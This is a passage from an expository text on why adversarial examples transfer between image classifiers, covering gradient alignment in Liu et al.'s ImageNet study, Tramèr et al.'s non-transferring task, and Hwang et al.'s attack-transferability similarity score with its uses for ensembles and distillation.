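MNIST is simple enough that even linear models do well on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five networks trained on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 images that all five classified correctly. The table gives the size of each change to the images, as a root mean square on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and the accuracy of the networks that the attack was not made for. For random noise, it gives the accuracy of all five.

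| Change to the image | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack on one network | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84% to 100% |
| Large attack along one network's gradient | about 23.5 | 7% to 25% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 67% to 86% |

Small attacks hardly transferred, while large ones usually did, and far more often than noise of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that attacks transfer because different models have similar weights, which would make their gradients point the same way. Liu and colleagues found that different models' gradients were almost perpendicular on ImageNet. The average cosine between two networks' gradients at the same image was between 0.01 and 0.04, or angles of about 88 to 89 degrees.

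These small cosines are still well above chance. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely, so the average over 100 images would be close to zero. The networks therefore share a small part of their gradients, and a rough calculation suggests that this part may be enough for attacks to transfer.

The gradients of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet have an average cosine of 0.02. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet has a size of about 0.24 on the table's scale, for an image of medium brightness. If GoogLeNet's boundary were flat, a step along VGG-16's gradient would have to be 50 times as long to reach it, which gives a size of about 12. In Liu and colleagues' results, GoogLeNet classified 84% of the images correctly when attacks on VGG-16 had a size of 1.55, below this value, but only 7% when they had a size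 of 23.7, above it.

The calculation shows that attacks can transfer often between models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular, but it is only a rough model. By the same reasoning, random noise would need a size of about 94 to fool GoogLeNet. Noise of size 36.5 fooled it on 64% of the images, so the boundary is clearly not flat over such distances.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the region where each network gives the correct label, on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. The plane's axes were VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The edges of the five networks' regions lined up well, but VGG-16's region had a small hole close to the photograph that the others lacked. A small perturbation could end inside that hole and fool only VGG-16, which may be one reason such perturbations transfer badly. The plots cover one image and one plane, so they illustrate the idea of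 aligned boundaries more than they establish it.

The networks were less alike in which classes lay beyond the boundary of the correct class. When attacks on VGG-16 fooled both VGG-16 and another network, the two gave the same wrong label in only 15% to 21% of cases. Attacks designed to produce a chosen label produced it on another network only 0% to 4% of the time. A transferred attack therefore shows that the boundary of the correct class is in roughly the same place in both networks, but not that the same class lies on the other side.

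Attacks on several networks at once were more successful. When Liu and colleagues made perturbations against four of the networks together, the fifth classified at most 6% of the altered images correctly, although the perturbations were smaller than in the earlier tests. When the perturbations were meant to produce a chosen label, the fifth network gave that label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network was the fifth. Combining networks helps because the shared part of their gradients adds up while the rest partly cancels. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.02, the average of four has a cosine of about 0.04 with a fifth.

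Liu and colleagues note that, in concurrent work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation made for one ImageNet network also fools others. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group tested only whether the label changed, not whether it changed to a chosen one. Because a universal perturbation is the same for every image, its success on a second network can't come from a chance resemblance between the two networks' boundaries around one image.

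### A case in which transfer fails

Some perturbations fool many models without being made for any of them. Tramèr and colleagues moved images of 3s and 7s a distance of 4 towards the mean of the other class. The correct digit was still obvious to a person, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

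If a linear classifier's boundary passes midway between the two class means, the line from one mean to the other crosses it at the midpoint, however far the boundary is tilted. Two linear classifiers can therefore tilt in different directions and still be vulnerable to the same perturbation along this line. Tramèr and colleagues extend the argument to models that apply a linear classifier to features computed from the image. The perturbation still works if moving between the means in pixel space also moves the features from one class mean towards the other. Their quadratic and fully connected models met this condition, but their convolutional network did not, which is consistent with its smaller loss of accuracy.

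They then built a task on which attacks don't transfer. They allowed pixel values to be negative and altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The sign of the two pixels' product gives the class, but no weighted sum of them does. A linear classifier therefore has to rely on the digit itself, while a quadratic classifier can use the product.

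Both classifiers remained easy to attack. The linear one failed when the shape of the digit changed, and the quadratic one failed when the sign pattern of the central pixels changed. Neither attack fooled the other classifier. On the unaltered digits, however, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the same two kinds of model. So two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

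### Explanations of transfer

A first-order calculation identifies what an attack needs in order to transfer. Let F be the target's logit difference, negative at the image and zero on the boundary, and let θ be the angle between the attack and the target's gradient. An attack of length ε raises F by about ε‖∇F‖cos θ, so it reaches the target's boundary when

ε cos θ ≥ |F| / ‖∇F‖.

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate of the target's margin. Transfer is therefore more likely when the attack is longer, the gradients are more closely aligned or the target's margin is smaller. Of these three factors, only gradient alignment concerns how similar the two models are.

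The accuracy of this calculation depends on curvature. As with certificates, if no second derivative of F exceeds M in size, the rise in F differs from its first-order value by at most ½Mε². With a logit gap of 4, a slope of 8 and M = 1, an attack of length 0.66 is certain to transfer if cos θ is 0.8. If cos θ is 0.02, every attack shorter than 2.7 is certain to fail, and reducing M to 0.1 raises that limit to 7.5.

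A smooth target therefore makes transfer more predictable, but not more likely. It guarantees that attacks succeed when the gradients are aligned and fail when they are not. Flattening two networks thus won't stop attacks from transferring between them unless their gradients also differ.

The smoothness of the *source* network also matters because an attack may exploit a small irregularity in its boundary that no other network has, like the hole in VGG-16's region. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this with an attack that stays within the region around an image where a ReLU network is exactly linear. The attack fooled the first network on 93% of the test digits, but only 17% of its successful perturbations fooled a second network, compared with about 95% of those from a step along the gradient. A source network with fewer such irregularities should therefore produce attacks that transfer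 better.

None of this explains why separately trained networks should have aligned gradients or similar boundaries. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports two proposed explanations. The first is that different models learn similar functions from the same task, and the second is that classifiers relying on the same weak features can be fooled by changing those features. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the second, because a new network could learn useful patterns from perturbations made for an old one.

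The two proposals are compatible, but they imply different conditions under which transfer should fail. If similar functions were enough for transfer, models with nearly the same accuracy and labels should share adversarial examples. The task with the two central pixels contradicts this, since both classifiers label the images almost identically and differ only in the features they use. Shared features therefore explain transfer better in that task. The question is harder to settle on ImageNet because nobody can list the features that two large networks use.

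### A similarity score based on attacks

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, reverse the argument and use transfer to measure how alike two networks are. Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), works as follows:

1. Take the images that both networks classify correctly.
2. Make an adversarial version of each image for network A and another for network B.
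3. Calculate the percentage of A's adversarial images that fool B and the percentage of B's that fool A.
4. Average the two percentages and take the natural logarithm.

If A's attacks fool B on 20% of the images and B's fool A on 12%, the average is 16% and the score is log 16, or 2.77. The highest possible score is log 100, or 4.61. A small minimum value keeps the logarithm finite when no attack transfers. Averaging makes the score symmetric but hides any difference between the two directions.

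Hwang and colleagues applied the score to 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. This narrow range is an advantage over the comparison by Somepalli and colleagues, in which some architectures were much more accurate than others. Hwang and colleagues used 5,000 images and projected gradient descent with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. On a sample of eight networks, the scores from AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98 with those from projected gradient descent.

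They interpret the score as the approximate distance between two boundaries, assuming an ideal attack that stops just past the first boundary. A real attack of this size goes much farther. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 8/255 moves it an l2 distance of about 12, while the DeepFool figure for GoogLeNet corresponds to about 0.4. The score is therefore better understood as the share of weaknesses two networks have in common at one attack size.

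### Which networks are alike

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its activation function and type of normalisation. They trained a regression model to predict how similar two networks are from the components that differ between them. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer, known as the stem, mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions or the use of attention. Variants of convolution designed for efficiency made little difference.

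They also sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity, a number they chose in advance. Most ResNets fell into one group, and most networks designed by automated search fell into another. The design of the stem, where the network first processes the image, sometimes affected the grouping more than the basic type of network did. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but it was grouped with Swin-T and other transformers whose first layer also cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Two networks built from simple fully connected layers were in the same group as the standard vision transformers, which also use patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

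These components usually occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Transformers, for example, tend to share the same normalisation, activation function and kind of stem. Training methods also differ between architectures and have a large effect of their own. The table converts the average scores back into the percentage of attacks that transfer.

| Networks compared | Average score | Attacks that transfer |
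|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different random seeds | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50, different learning rates and similar settings | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different training methods | 3.44 | 31% |
| The 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that a new architecture adds more diversity than retraining an old one. The averages support this, but most of the drop from 69% to 15% occurs when only the training method changes. As they acknowledge, the 69 networks also differ in how their developers trained them, so architecture alone may account for less than the last row suggests. However, some of the ResNet-50s were trained in unusual ways, such as on a billion unlabelled images, which probably made them more diverse than a typical set.

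### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. Hwang and colleagues averaged the logits of all 2,346 possible pairs of their networks and measured how far each pair's error rate fell below the average of its two networks' error rates. More similar pairs gained less, with a correlation of −0.32. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in gains, although they call the correlation strong.

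With five networks, the error rate fell by 12.6% when all came from one group, 14.1% when each came from a different group, and 14.0% when they were chosen at random. The score is therefore more useful for avoiding near-duplicates than for finding a very good combination.

The results for distillation are less clear. Hwang and colleagues trained 25 small vision transformers, each with a different teacher. When the teacher was also a transformer, students did better with more similar teachers (a correlation of 0.70). When it wasn't, they did better with less similar ones (−0.51). Only the second correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the reported p-values imply that there were only about seven transformer teachers. Hwang and colleagues conjecture that a similar teacher is easy to imitate, whereas a very different one keeps the student from overfitting.

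### Cost and reliability

Hwang and colleagues compared their attack score with the label-grid score of Somepalli and colleagues, which measures how often two networks predict the same label for points on planes through three images. They calculated both scores for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten samples. With the least computation they tried, the standard deviation between samples was 4.5 percentage points for the label-grid score and 1.9 for the attack score before taking the logarithm. With ten times as much computation, the standard deviations were 1.5 and 0.8.

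They also estimate that the label-grid score takes 4.9 times as much computation at the usual settings. That estimate counts each attack step as one pass through the network, but a step requires a forward and a backward pass. Counting both reduces the ratio to about 2.5. The label grid is also harder to use on ImageNet, where 1,000 classes can form about 166 million combinations of three, compared with 120 for CIFAR-10.

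The label-grid score covers the regions between images, while the attack score covers the few directions in which a network is weakest, so the more stable score isn't necessarily the better measure of similarity. Hwang and colleagues therefore also tested which score best predicted the benefit of combining two networks. Among eight networks, only the attack score predicted it. The label-grid score and the boundary gaps of Tramèr and colleagues showed almost no relationship to the benefit, or a slight one in the wrong direction. The test covered only 28 pairs of networks, and an ensemble's accuracy is just one possible test of similarity.

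### Robust networks

The attack score is hard to interpret for networks that resist attacks. Even two identical copies of a robust network get a score well below 4.61, because many attacks fail on the network they were made for. Hwang and colleagues compared five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each trained with a different adversarial training method. The average score was 3.15, slightly lower than the 3.27 for ordinary ResNet-50s with different training methods. They conclude that adversarial training methods differ from one another about as much as ordinary training methods do.

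The comparison changes if one counts only the attacks that worked on the network they were made for. The five ResNet-18s' score of 3.15 means that about 23% of attacks transferred. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 54% under a strong attack, so attacks made for that network fooled it on about 37% of the images it had classified correctly. If the five ResNet-18s were similarly robust, well over half of the attacks that worked on one of them also worked on another. For the ordinary ResNet-50s, where almost every attack works on the network it was made for, the share was about a quarter.

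By this measure, robust networks are more alike than ordinary ones, possibly because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, which leaves fewer ways to classify the images. But the calculation combines different datasets and architectures. A proper test would train robust and ordinary networks on the same data, then divide each transfer rate by the attacks' success rate on the network they were made for.
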